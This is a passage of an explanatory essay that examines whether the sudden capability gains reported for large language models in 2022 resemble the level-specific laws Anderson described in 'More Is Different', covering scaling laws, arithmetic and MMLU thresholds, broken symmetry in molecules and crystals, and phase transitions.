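# "More Is Different" and emergent abilities in language models: are capability thresholds new laws?

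## The sudden gains in ability reported in 2022

Emergent abilities are skills that appear in large language models but are missing from smaller models of the same kind. The term became common after Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which collected dozens of cases in which a model's test score stayed at the level of guessing as the model grew, then climbed steeply. They traced the general idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that each level of organisation in nature has its own laws. Anderson wrote about matter and the sciences that study it, whereas the 2022 findings concern test scores. Whether the two kinds of emergence are alike depends partly on what the researchers measured and how.

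### Language models, scale and loss

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and estimates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Tokens are short words or fragments of words. To write, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Today's models are neural networks, which are long chains of additions and multiplications whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters.

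According to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these numbers start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them repeatedly so that the network becomes more likely to turn its inputs into the desired outputs. During pre-training, the long first phase, the desired output is the next token in an existing text. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand, and developers find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards. The term has since widened, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to models that process images, computer code and commands to other software. The cases reported in 2022 come almost entirely from models that handled text.

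Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of parameters, the amount of text it was trained on, or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. With the amount of text fixed, compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. Training a network of this type takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the largest version needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. The table in Wei and colleagues gives 3.14 × 10²³.

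Models with different numbers of parameters can also take similar amounts of compute to train. Chinchilla, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, has a quarter of the parameters of the older Gopher (70 billion against 280 billion) but took about the same compute, since DeepMind trained it on roughly four times as much text. For this reason Wei and colleagues put compute on the horizontal axis of their main plots. They also plotted the results against parameters, and the curves looked much the same.

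Training drives down a single number, the pre-training loss. For each token in a text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, takes its natural logarithm and reverses the sign. The loss is the average of these values over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

The true next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, 1.39 if it gave one quarter, and nothing if it gave a probability of one. Researchers often quote the perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss L, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. On the Penn Tree Bank, an old standard collection of English text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, against 35.8 for the best earlier model without special training for that collection. The loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02.

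The loss is useful for planning expensive training runs because it falls predictably with compute. The relationship is a power law, L ≈ a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, whatever the model's size. Brown and colleagues checked this with their eight models and six smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. They extended the known trend by two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it. Such formulas, called scaling laws, have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer who has trained a few small models can estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

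### Few-shot prompting and task scores

The loss is an average over every kind of text, but most people want a model for particular tasks. To learn whether a model can add, translate or answer questions on law, researchers give it a test and count the right answers. Before GPT-3, they usually fine-tuned the model first, training it further on thousands of labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning produces good scores, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the skill came from the general training.

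Brown and colleagues popularised few-shot prompting, which needs no further training of the model. The researcher writes out some solved examples, adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the text. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt held fifty solved problems in plain words (what is 98 plus 45, with the answer 143), followed by a new problem without its answer. On three-digit addition, the full GPT-3 scored 34% with an instruction alone, 65.5% with one example and about 80% with fifty.

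The model is unlikely to have memorised most of the sums in the test. The OpenAI team searched the model's training text for the test's 2,000 three-digit additions, written in two notations, and found 17. The search could have missed sums written in other ways, but the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests calculation more than recall.

A task score measures one skill, while the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Three-digit sums make up a vanishing share of the text on the internet, so a model could go from failing at them to doing them well with no visible change in its average loss. The loss also reflects progress that a score can miss. Suppose that a model raises the probability of a correct one-token answer from one in a thousand to one in ten, while some wrong answer remains the most probable. The loss on that token drops from 6.9 to 2.3, but a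 test that takes the model's top answer still counts a failure. The main dispute about the jumps of 2022 soon became how far such scoring explains them. Finally, the score expected from blind guessing depends on the form of the test. It is 25% with four options, 50% with two, and practically zero on a sum with a free answer.

In Brown and colleagues' few-shot results, the same increase in scale affected scores on two tests very differently. One of them, TriviaQA, is a set of general-knowledge questions that the models answered without looking anything up.

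| Parameters | Training FLOPs | TriviaQA (%) | Two-digit addition (%) | Three-digit addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.90 |
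| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 71.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

The TriviaQA score rises with each larger model, never by more than 14 points. Accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1% through the first six models, across a fiftyfold increase in compute. The sixth model has 6.7 billion parameters. Accuracy then rises to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the first six scores would have expected the seventh and eighth to be near zero. Accuracy on two-digit addition jumps earlier, from 12% to 56% between two models that differ less than twofold in compute.

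The last row is harder to interpret, though, because compute grows almost fourteenfold between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained no model in between. The rise from 8% to 80% could therefore be sudden or fairly gradual. The rise in two-digit addition is better evidence of a sudden gain because the models on either side of it are so close in size.

### What Wei and colleagues meant by "emergent"

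Two years later, Wei and colleagues surveyed results of this sort. They gathered scores that other teams had published for several families of models, including GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and plotted each score against training compute, a plot called a scaling curve. They defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models".

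Taken by itself, the definition is very loose. A skill that improved a little with each larger model would also fit it, being absent in the smallest models and present in the largest. CSET points out that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the surrounding text relies on both. That text describes a stricter pattern, in which performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises to well above random. Because the smaller models' results give no hint of the rise, the paper concludes that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from them. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this the most used definition in the academic literature and say it added unpredictability and the size of the gain to older ideas of emergence.

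"Present" here means only that the score has begun to rise from its floor. For three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3, Wei and colleagues put the emergent scale, the model size at which this rise begins, at 13 billion parameters. At that size, the model still got more than 90% of the additions wrong. For four- and five-digit sums they put it at 175 billion, where accuracy was about 25% and 10% respectively. A model may need to be far larger than the emergent scale before anyone could rely on the skill.

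"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also counts a prompting or fine-tuning technique as emergent if it fails to help small models, or harms them, but begins to help at some larger size. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show intermediate steps before each final answer. On a set of mathematical word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOPs, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only near 100 billion. Other techniques help at much smaller sizes. Writing out intermediate results improved a fine-tuned LaMDA's eight-digit addition from only 40 million parameters.

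### The main cases

The best-known curves come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many research groups. Its arithmetic test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and the prompt contained two solved examples. GPT-3 and LaMDA models both scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs for GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) and at about five times as much, 10²³ FLOPs, for LaMDA (68 billion). These thresholds are fairly well located because the next smaller model used roughly half as much compute in the GPT-3 family and a fifth as much in the LaMDA family. Scores rose similarly at around the same scale on unscrambling the letters of a word, converting phonetic spelling into ordinary spelling, and answering questions in Persian.

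*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports results for newer models on a different, stricter test that required the first 15 significant digits of each sum. GPT-5 added correctly in 98.4% of cases with its reasoning setting at maximum and in 76.6% at minimum. Llama 4 Maverick, the least accurate model in the comparison, still got half the sums right without any reasoning phase.

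MMLU (Massive Multi-task Language Understanding) tests knowledge rather than calculation, using 57 exams in subjects such as mathematics, history and law. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOPs (10 billion parameters) or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs (70 to 280 billion parameters) did far better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it might mean that broad factual knowledge needs a minimum scale, at least in models that cannot look things up. Scores rose most in the humanities and social science and least in science and mathematics.

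The location of the MMLU threshold is much less certain than that of the arithmetic one. The paper's table lists no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold step in compute, and the corresponding step for Chinchilla is 66-fold. A score that improved steadily across such a gap would look exactly like a jump on the published plot. The MMLU curves establish that small models guess and big ones do not, but they give little evidence of how abruptly the change comes. On TriviaQA, by contrast, GPT-3 gained knowledge smoothly at every size, including the sizes at which it was still guessing on MMLU.

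TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers questions truthfully. Its creators chose the questions adversarially against GPT-3 models, and GPT-3 accordingly never rose above chance at any size. Gopher did, but only in its largest version, at 5 × 10²³ FLOPs and 280 billion parameters, where its score jumped to more than 20% above random. GPT-3's flat results must be partly due to how the creators chose the questions, so they are weak evidence that small models in general lack the ability. The test's format also matters. In the original study, larger GPT-3 models repeated human falsehoods more often than smaller ones, whereas Gopher's gain came on a multiple-choice version, in which a model only has to pick the true answer from a list.

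The best support for the claim of surprise comes from a small case, the Word in Context task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance (50%), even at 175 billion parameters, and neither did the largest Chinchilla. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that it failed because it reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM kept the one-directional design and rose clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so a larger model of the same general type was enough. PaLM's training data also differed from GPT-3's, however, so scale may not explain the whole improvement.

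"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" sorts 210 BIG-Bench tasks into those that improved smoothly with scale, those that emerged with LaMDA or GPT-3, those that emerged only with PaLM, and those on which every model remained at chance. Forty tasks fitted none of these groups, for instance because the test had too few questions to give a stable score. Two co-authors did the sorting by hand. They acknowledged that "near-random" involves judgement, so they counted a task as emergent only when both were confident. They found no type of task that was clearly prone to emergence. Analogies and the detection of word senses had a high share of emergent tasks, but arithmetic, the source of the most famous examples, had a fairly low one. Berti and colleagues put the whole catalogue at 137 abilities.

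The survey contains many curves that stay flat and then begin to rise at a particular scale. Some of these onsets are sharp and well located, as in addition, while others are inferred from two data points far apart in scale. The survey also reports the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. This loss was improving even where the scores were still flat, but the survey does not explain why an ability appears at one scale and not at another. A statement such as "GPT-3 models begin to add three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs" somewhat resembles a law, because it connects a measurable quantity to a change in behaviour and holds without reference to any of the billions of parameters inside the network. Is such a threshold a new law in Anderson's sense?

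## What Anderson meant by new laws at each level

Anderson wrote "More Is Different" (1972) partly to defend his own branch of physics, condensed matter, which studies large collections of atoms such as crystals, magnets and superconductors. Some of his colleagues regarded this work as applying laws that particle physicists had already found. The paper quotes a well-known passage by the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which uses them to explain phenomena. Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist repeat the passage at a meeting on the fundamental problems of condensed matter physics and urge the audience to accept that the field had few such problems or none.

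In "More Is Different", Anderson argued for new laws, concepts and properties at each level, but the word "emergence" appears nowhere in the essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025). In a later magazine column, *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991), he described the essay's subject as the "emergent property" of a new symmetry, and explained that philosophers had used "emergent" since the nineteenth century for properties that do not already exist in the underlying system.

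### Reductionism without constructionism

Anderson accepted reductionism, the view that a single set of fundamental laws governs all matter, including human minds and bodies. He rejected what he called constructionism, the further belief that someone who knows those laws can rebuild the rest of science from them. A physicist who takes a magnet apart and finds nothing that violates the laws for electrons has evidence for reductionism. If constructionism were true, someone who had never seen a magnet could work out from those laws that magnets exist and how they behave. Anderson thought this hopeless for large or complex things, because the behaviour of many particles is not a simple extrapolation from the behaviour of a few.

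Anderson ordered the sciences so that the objects of each obey the laws of the one below. The physics of solids rests on particle physics, chemistry on the physics of many bodies, molecular biology on chemistry, and cell biology on molecular biology. Further up, psychology rests on physiology, and the social sciences on psychology. At each stage, he claimed, scientists need "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations", and finding them takes as much creativity as the stage below did. For example, every electron in a flask of acid obeys quantum mechanics. But a chemist who predicts that the acid will dissolve zinc relies on the concept of acidity, which does not appear in the equation for an electron.

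*Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* takes the point of Anderson's ladder of sciences to be that a system can obey laws without being fully determined by them. Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form. The laws of physics make the two equally likely, yet living things use almost only one. An organism's proteins obey those laws, but the laws alone do not determine which form it uses.

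Anderson's new laws involve no new forces and hold alongside the same fundamental laws at every scale. He wrote that almost everything he discussed obeys ordinary electrodynamics and quantum theory. He expressly set aside cases where physicists need different theories at different scales, such as general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for the atom. Years later, he told a congressional panel that the new laws "don't contradict the laws of elementary particles" and are "simply independent of them".

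Philosophers disagree about how much Anderson was claiming, according to the philosopher Paul Mainwood's Oxford thesis, *Is More Different?* (2006). Mainwood observes that Anderson sometimes calls the laws of large systems fundamental and sometimes the research into them. Many philosophers therefore credit him only with a point about method, that a condensed-matter physicist's research is as basic as anyone's. Mainwood thinks Anderson meant more, and splits his position into two claims. The first is that the smallest constituents of matter and their laws fix everything else. The second is that some properties of large systems are so different that they and their laws are in no way inferior in status to those of the smallest constituents. The particle physicist Steven Weinberg, Anderson's best-known opponent, denied the second claim and gave the physics of the very small a privileged place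 in scientific explanation. Anderson's examples better support the point about method, since they mostly show which concepts physicists needed to understand a phenomenon.

### From ammonia to sugar

The philosopher C. D. Broad had stated the general idea in almost the same terms fifty years before the essay, according to *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023). Anderson did not know of Broad's version, and he added a specific mechanism, broken symmetry. In his definition, a system has a symmetry if it looks the same from different viewpoints. The laws that govern atoms look the same in a mirror, apart from violations too weak to affect ordinary matter. Anderson asked how an object that obeys such laws can still have a left-handed or right-handed shape.

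Anderson began with ammonia, a molecule of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms that he had worked with as a graduate student. Chemists draw it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. The nitrogen has a slight negative charge and the hydrogens a positive one, so the pyramid should have an electric dipole moment, a separation of charge along its axis. But his professor was teaching him that nothing has a dipole moment. The professor's theorem turned out to apply only to stationary states, those that do not change with time. An ammonia pyramid turns inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second, because the nitrogen can get through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb.

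Suppose that an isolated molecule starts with its nitrogen on top. In the usual textbook treatment, the probability of finding the nitrogen underneath after a time t is

P(t) = sin²(πft)

where f is the inversion frequency. For ammonia, P reaches one after 1/(2f), or about 17 trillionths of a second. Only an equal combination of the pyramid and its inverse stays the same over time, and in that combination the two dipole moments cancel.

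Anderson then considered heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape as ammonia but phosphorus in place of nitrogen, weighs twice as much and, he wrote, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, which also has fluorine in place of hydrogen, had not been seen to invert at a measurable rate, although in theory it should do so in a reasonable time. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never invert, either by tunnelling or through thermal agitation at normal temperatures, and all those made by living things spiral in the same sense. For sugar, he concluded, one has to forget about inversion, and the symmetry laws are "not repealed, but broken".

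The formula for P(t) is the same for every isolated molecule in the series, and only f falls. Once f is so small that ft stays near zero for as long as anyone could watch, P stays near zero too. A chemist can then ignore inversion and treat handedness as a permanent property of the molecule. That property supports generalisations of its own, such as which way a solution of the sugar turns polarised light. The new description becomes the better one wherever inversion takes much longer than the processes that interest the chemist, so there is no exact value of f at which it begins.

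Anderson's figure for hydrogen phosphide is badly wrong. He put its inversion rate at a tenth of ammonia's, but the calculated rate is at least eight billion times lower than ammonia's. Spectroscopists detect inversion as a small gap between two energy levels, measured in inverse centimetres. Multiplying the gap by the speed of light in centimetres per second gives f, the number of inversions a second. For ammonia, McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the subject across the sciences, gives a gap of about 0.8, hence 2.4 × 10¹⁰ inversions a second, close to Anderson's number. By 2016, experimenters had looked for inversion in hydrogen phosphide for more than 80 years without seeing it. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, calculated that the gap in its lowest energy state is at most 10⁻¹⁰, which gives at most three inversions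 a second.

The drop is so large because the energy barrier to inversion rises along with the weight. To invert, the molecule has to pass through a flat arrangement, which McKenzie estimates takes 0.22 electronvolts in ammonia and 1.5 in hydrogen phosphide. Tunnelling slows roughly exponentially as a barrier grows higher and wider, so a barrier seven times as high slows it enormously. Ammonia, hydrogen phosphide and phosphorus trifluoride all have four atoms. The mass and the barrier grow in this first part of the series, but the number of atoms increases only when Anderson gets to sugar.

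Anderson's conclusion still holds after the correction, and the new calculations illustrate it better than his own figures did. Sousa-Silva and colleagues had earlier catalogued 16 billion spectral transitions of hydrogen phosphide by treating the molecule as a rigid pyramid that cannot invert. When they allowed it to invert, the predicted inversion rate rose steadily with the energy of the molecule's bending vibration, from at most three a second in the lowest state to about 5 × 10⁸ a second after seven steps of excitation. The numerical error in the higher rate is up to 40%. Whether the molecule can be treated as having a fixed shape therefore depends on the purpose, and the change from one case to the other is gradual.

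### Why a sharp transition needs infinitely many parts

In Anderson's argument, sharp changes appear only in very large bodies. He led up to them with the example of the atomic nucleus, which physicists realised in the early 1950s can be shaped like a football or a plate. The discovery needed no new fundamental law, but he thought it would have been extremely difficult to derive from the existing ones. Part of the difficulty is that three or ten particles whirling about one another have no definite shape. Only a body of infinitely many particles does, in what physicists call the limit N → ∞. A real nucleus has an imperfect version of the spectrum that such a body would have, and physicists recognise its shape from the resemblance. Deriving the shape from the fundamental laws by computer would take two steps that Anderson called impossible: solving a problem with infinitely many bodies, and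 then applying the answer to a finite system.

The crystal was Anderson's main example of an object with less symmetry than the laws it obeys. Those laws are the same at every point in space. A liquid, on average, also looks the same after a shift of any length, but a crystal looks the same only after a shift by a whole number of steps in its lattice. It has a regular pattern that does not appear in the laws, and it is also rigid. Its atoms have less energy when they keep fixed positions relative to one another, so a push on one side moves the whole body. Some crystals have an electric dipole moment, and the state with the opposite moment has exactly the same energy. But a crystal is so large that neither heat nor tunnelling would turn one state into the other within the age of the universe.

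Anderson wrote that it is "not only convenient but essential" to treat the change into such states as mathematically sharp in the limit N → ∞. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, a paper by a philosopher of physics, explains why the limit matters. To work out how a body behaves at temperature T, physicists add up a term for each possible arrangement of its parts:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

Here E is the energy of the arrangement and k is a constant of nature. Physicists get quantities such as magnetisation from the logarithm of Z and its slopes. When the number of parts, N, is finite, Z is normally a smooth function of the temperature and any outside field, and so is everything derived from it. A true jump or corner can appear only when N is infinite. Butterfield grants that this is not a rigorous theorem, though physicists widely accept it.

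His illustration is a model magnet in which each atom points either up (+1) or down (−1). For a single atom, the average direction is tanh h, where h is the strength of the outside field relative to the disturbance from heat. This average rises gradually from −1 to +1 as the field changes from down to up. With more atoms, neighbours keep one another aligned, and most of the rise happens in a narrower range around h = 0. In the extreme case, where all N atoms always point the same way, the average is tanh(Nh). At h = 0.01, that is 0.01 for one atom, 0.76 for a hundred and practically 1 for a thousand. The curve is smooth for every finite N and becomes a vertical step only at infinity.

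Taken strictly, this would mean that no real kettle of water boils, because every kettle holds a finite number of molecules. Butterfield endorses Mainwood's proposal that a finite body undergoes a phase transition if the formula for it approaches one with a true jump or corner as N goes to infinity. One can also require that N be large enough, or the curve steep enough, to exclude cases such as four model atoms in a square. "Large enough" is vague, as is "boil", and Butterfield thinks the vagueness is acceptable. On this account, the kettle undergoes a very steep but smooth change, and only the infinite model has a perfectly sharp transition.

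### Four marks of a level-specific law

Anderson never listed the features that make a law new at its level, and Mainwood advises against looking for a definition that covers every use of "emergence". Still, one can draw four features from the essay and the writers who took it up. Such a law has its own variables, holds across many cases, is insensitive to lower-level detail, and is consistent with the lower laws but not easy to derive from them.

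Anderson himself called for new variables. He challenged readers to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics without using the molecule's pyramid shape, which no stationary state has. Sousa-Silva and colleagues' calculation for hydrogen phosphide supports him, because it still starts from an energy surface whose low points are two pyramids. Anderson's examples suggest a demanding test for a new variable, that scientists cannot explain the phenomenon without it. A weaker test would require only that no single part has the variable. Mainwood notes that a body's total mass would pass this weaker test. Pressure and temperature would pass too, though they follow fairly simply from the statistics of molecules. McKenzie, by contrast, uses the weaker test to define emergence, which lets in a great many unremarkable cases.

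The requirement that laws be general also comes from Anderson, who asked for new "generalizations" at each stage. The statement that molecules with high enough barriers keep their handedness is closer to a law than the statement that one sugar molecule does. Anderson's broadest example is broken symmetry, whose rules cover superconductors, liquid crystals and several kinds of magnet.

The idea of insensitivity to detail comes mainly from later writers. Anderson only hinted at it when he said that the lost symmetry leaves behind nothing except certain characteristic behaviours, such as sound waves. The physicists Laughlin and Pines made it central in *The Theory of Everything* (2000). They call a stable state of matter a "quantum protectorate" if a higher organising principle alone determines its general behaviour at low energies. In their simplest case, an insulating crystal at low energies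 carries only sound waves, whatever its atoms are, so a physicist who measures the sound learns little about the atoms. But although the law has the same form in every crystal, numbers such as the speed of sound differ, and experimenters have to measure them. At high enough energies, the atomic detail shows again. Butterfield uses a related idea when he defines emergence as behaviour that is both novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, such as a body's own parts.

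Anderson argued that the laws at each level are consistent with the laws below them but not easily derived from them. He called synthesis, the building up of a system from its parts, "all but impossible", and pointed out that superconductivity went unexplained for thirty years after physicists had every law they needed. Laughlin and Pines make a stronger claim. They reckon that if describing one particle takes M numbers, describing k particles takes M to the power k, so with a thousand numbers per particle, ten particles need 10³⁰. They hold that no computer will ever solve the equations accurately for many more than ten particles, and that some exact results about large bodies cannot be deduced from the equations at all. But the computing argument shows only that brute-force calculation fails. A derivation might take another route, and Butterfield describes several. In his examples, which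 include phase transitions, one can deduce the new behaviour rigorously after letting N go to infinity, although a theory that keeps N finite does not yield it in its sharp form. He concludes that emergence and reduction are compatible. Anderson's more cautious claim holds on either view, since it requires only that derivation be extremely hard.

### How far Anderson thought the physics reached

Anderson speculated openly about levels beyond physics and chemistry. He suggested that DNA is a kind of crystal that carries information, regular enough to read but with units that vary from place to place. He thought that regular pulsing in time might be another form of order common to living things, and that specialisation of function might come next. He was not sure whether the development of life required any further breaking of symmetry.

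Anderson then wrote that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in the simplest cases of many-body physics and chemistry and the way it appears in truly complex cultural and biological systems. His one exception was that the relationship between a system and its parts is generally "intellectually a one-way street". Scientists can learn a great deal by taking a system apart, as biologists did when they reduced genetics to biochemistry, but can hardly ever work forwards from the parts. He also expected that each level could require its own concepts. He did not claim that broken symmetry or sharp transitions carry over to cultural and biological systems, though he closed with a line from Marx about quantity becoming quality and a reply by Hemingway about the rich.

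Nineteen years later, university departments had to judge applicants who worked on neural networks and learning systems. Anderson said such fields were leading physicists towards other sciences, including artificial intelligence. He welcomed a general science of complexity but feared that it might end up like General Systems Theory, which he considered a premature and lightweight attempt at an overall structure. He wrote that specific mechanisms sometimes bridge two subjects, but that researchers who value their integrity "do not attempt to force the integration".

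## What language-model papers took from Anderson

Anderson's title reached AI research about fifty years after the essay. In January 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published a short online piece that started from "More Is Different" and argued that larger AI systems would behave in ways nobody could predict by extending existing trends. Later that year, Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and described it as "rooted in" Anderson's essay. Several later papers also trace emergence to Anderson, including the best-known paper disputing the jumps in ability. These papers share the idea that a change in quantity produces a change in quality. Anderson wrote something very similar, but the papers mostly leave out his claim about new laws.

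### Steinhardt's version of the idea

Steinhardt read Anderson as arguing that quantitative changes can lead to qualitatively different and unexpected phenomena, and gave five examples. A little uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed densely enough sets off a nuclear reaction. Small molecules cannot hold a genome, but one as large as DNA can. A single water molecule is not wet. Ten thousand cars might get down a highway in 15 minutes, but twenty thousand at once could take more than an hour. In small populations nearly everybody had to farm or hunt, while in larger, denser ones many people could specialise in other work.

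Some of these changes are sudden, as with uranium, and others are gradual, as with specialisation. Steinhardt therefore called any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale "emergence" and kept "phase transition" for the sudden ones.

Anderson's essay also mentions DNA and specialisation, but DNA mattered to him because its units vary, not because it is large. An equally long molecule made of identical units would carry no genome. He described his remark on specialisation as speculation piled on speculation.

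Steinhardt did not attach a law to any of his examples, though he could have for traffic. Traffic engineers use a relation between how densely cars fill a road and how many get through per hour. A single car has neither of these variables, and the relation is much closer to what Anderson meant by a new generalisation than the fact that jams occur.

Steinhardt's point was about forecasting and did not depend on new laws. He thought that most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending trends, and that emergence gives them a reason to expect trends to break. He counted four breaks in the history of AI, at around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that they were becoming more frequent. He conceded in a note that selection and recency bias had probably affected his list, which is a serious weakness in an inference from four dates.

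The earliest of the four shows how broadly he applied the idea. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988, after storage had become far cheaper. A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. The quantitative change was in how much data researchers could afford to keep, and the qualitative change was that an old method became practical. A fall in the price of disks has little in common with Anderson's examples, which are bodies whose parts act on one another.

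### The last lines of the essay

Wei and colleagues defined emergence in general as "when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", then narrowed the definition to the abilities of language models. Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani gave a looser version in a popular article for Stanford HAI, *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), in which quantitative changes can result in "new behavior". They credited Anderson's essay with popularising the concept.

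The closest match in the essay comes at the end, where Anderson offered two examples from economics of "what I hope to have said". The first was Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. The second, which he thought summed the matter up even more clearly, was an exchange in Paris in the 1920s in which F. Scott Fitzgerald said that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answered that yes, they have more money.

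Hemingway's answer, that the rich have more money, can be read as a put-down, meaning that nothing else about them is special, or as a claim that having more is itself the difference. Both readings suit Anderson, who held that a large body contains nothing besides its particles and yet behaves unlike a few of them. Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence takes the Marx remark, that quantitative differences become qualitative ones, and applies it to a system and its behaviour. Taken alone, the remark leaves out levels of organisation and what scientists need to understand the new quality once it appears.

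The laws that Wei and colleagues mention in their introduction and definition are scaling laws, and they call an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extending those laws. In Anderson's view, the larger system has regularities of its own, which scientists must discover and state. A paper can show that an ability departs from a scaling law without finding a new regularity to replace it.

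Wei and colleagues also suggest explanations of a kind Anderson distrusted, which reason from how a network is built to what it can do. They argue that a task with a given number of successive steps might need a network with at least about that many layers, and that a test of broad knowledge might need enough parameters to store the knowledge. Such reasoning might still succeed for a particular threshold, and that threshold would then be a poor example of Anderson's thesis.

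### The case for citing Anderson

The citation still has substance. Anderson himself offered the Marx remark as an example of his point, so an author who reduces the essay to it is following his lead. In the body of the essay, he also wrote that his field had begun to explain "this shift from quantitative to qualitative differentiation". The explanation was broken symmetry, which the language-model papers left out when they borrowed his description of the shift.

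Wei and colleagues also echo Anderson's wording when they rule out extrapolating from smaller models. Anderson rejected "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", but he meant extrapolating from the parts of a system, whereas a smaller model is a smaller system of the same kind.

Even that difference is not absolute. When Anderson moved from ammonia to heavier molecules and then to sugar, he said he was studying "progressively bigger systems" to see whether a rule continued to hold. Researchers do much the same with models when they plot a scaling curve. Anderson also spoke of "scale change causing fundamental change", so it is fair to use his essay in a discussion of scale.

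Anderson also wrote that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably displays an entirely new and very beautiful symmetry", the passage that best supports the language-model papers' emphasis on abrupt, surprising jumps. But he immediately added that people had worked out the regularity of crystals in the mid-nineteenth century, partly from observation and without complicated reasoning. So a crystal's symmetry is much less surprising to someone who starts from crystals than to someone who starts from the laws for atoms.

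"More Is Different" gives no reason to expect sudden jumps in neural networks. Anderson's theory of sharp change concerned bulk matter and did not cover systems that learn. An author can cite him for the general pattern, but has to find the evidence for a jump and its mechanism elsewhere.

### Huberman and Hogg's phase transitions

Wei and colleagues did not keep Steinhardt's distinction between emergence and phase transitions. After defining emergent abilities, they wrote that such a qualitative change "is also known as a phase transition", a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. That sentence made sharpness part of what "emergent" meant. For this claim they cited a 1987 paper about AI by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center.

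Huberman and Hogg predicted that AI systems and models of the mind would change suddenly once their connectivity passed a critical value, according to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023). They expected to see such changes as AI systems scaled up to, say, millions of processors. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, a student essay on this line of research, explains their simplest model. One process sets off others, each of which sets off more, and z is the average number that each one starts directly. The average total, A, over d generations is

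A = 1 + z + z² + … + zᵈ⁻¹ = (1 − zᵈ)/(1 − z)

If z is below one, A approaches 1/(1 − z) as the generations continue, and the activity dies out. If z is one or more, A grows without limit. The formula gives these totals:

| Average number started by each process (z) | Total after 10 generations | Total after 100 generations | Total with no limit on generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
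| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | infinite |
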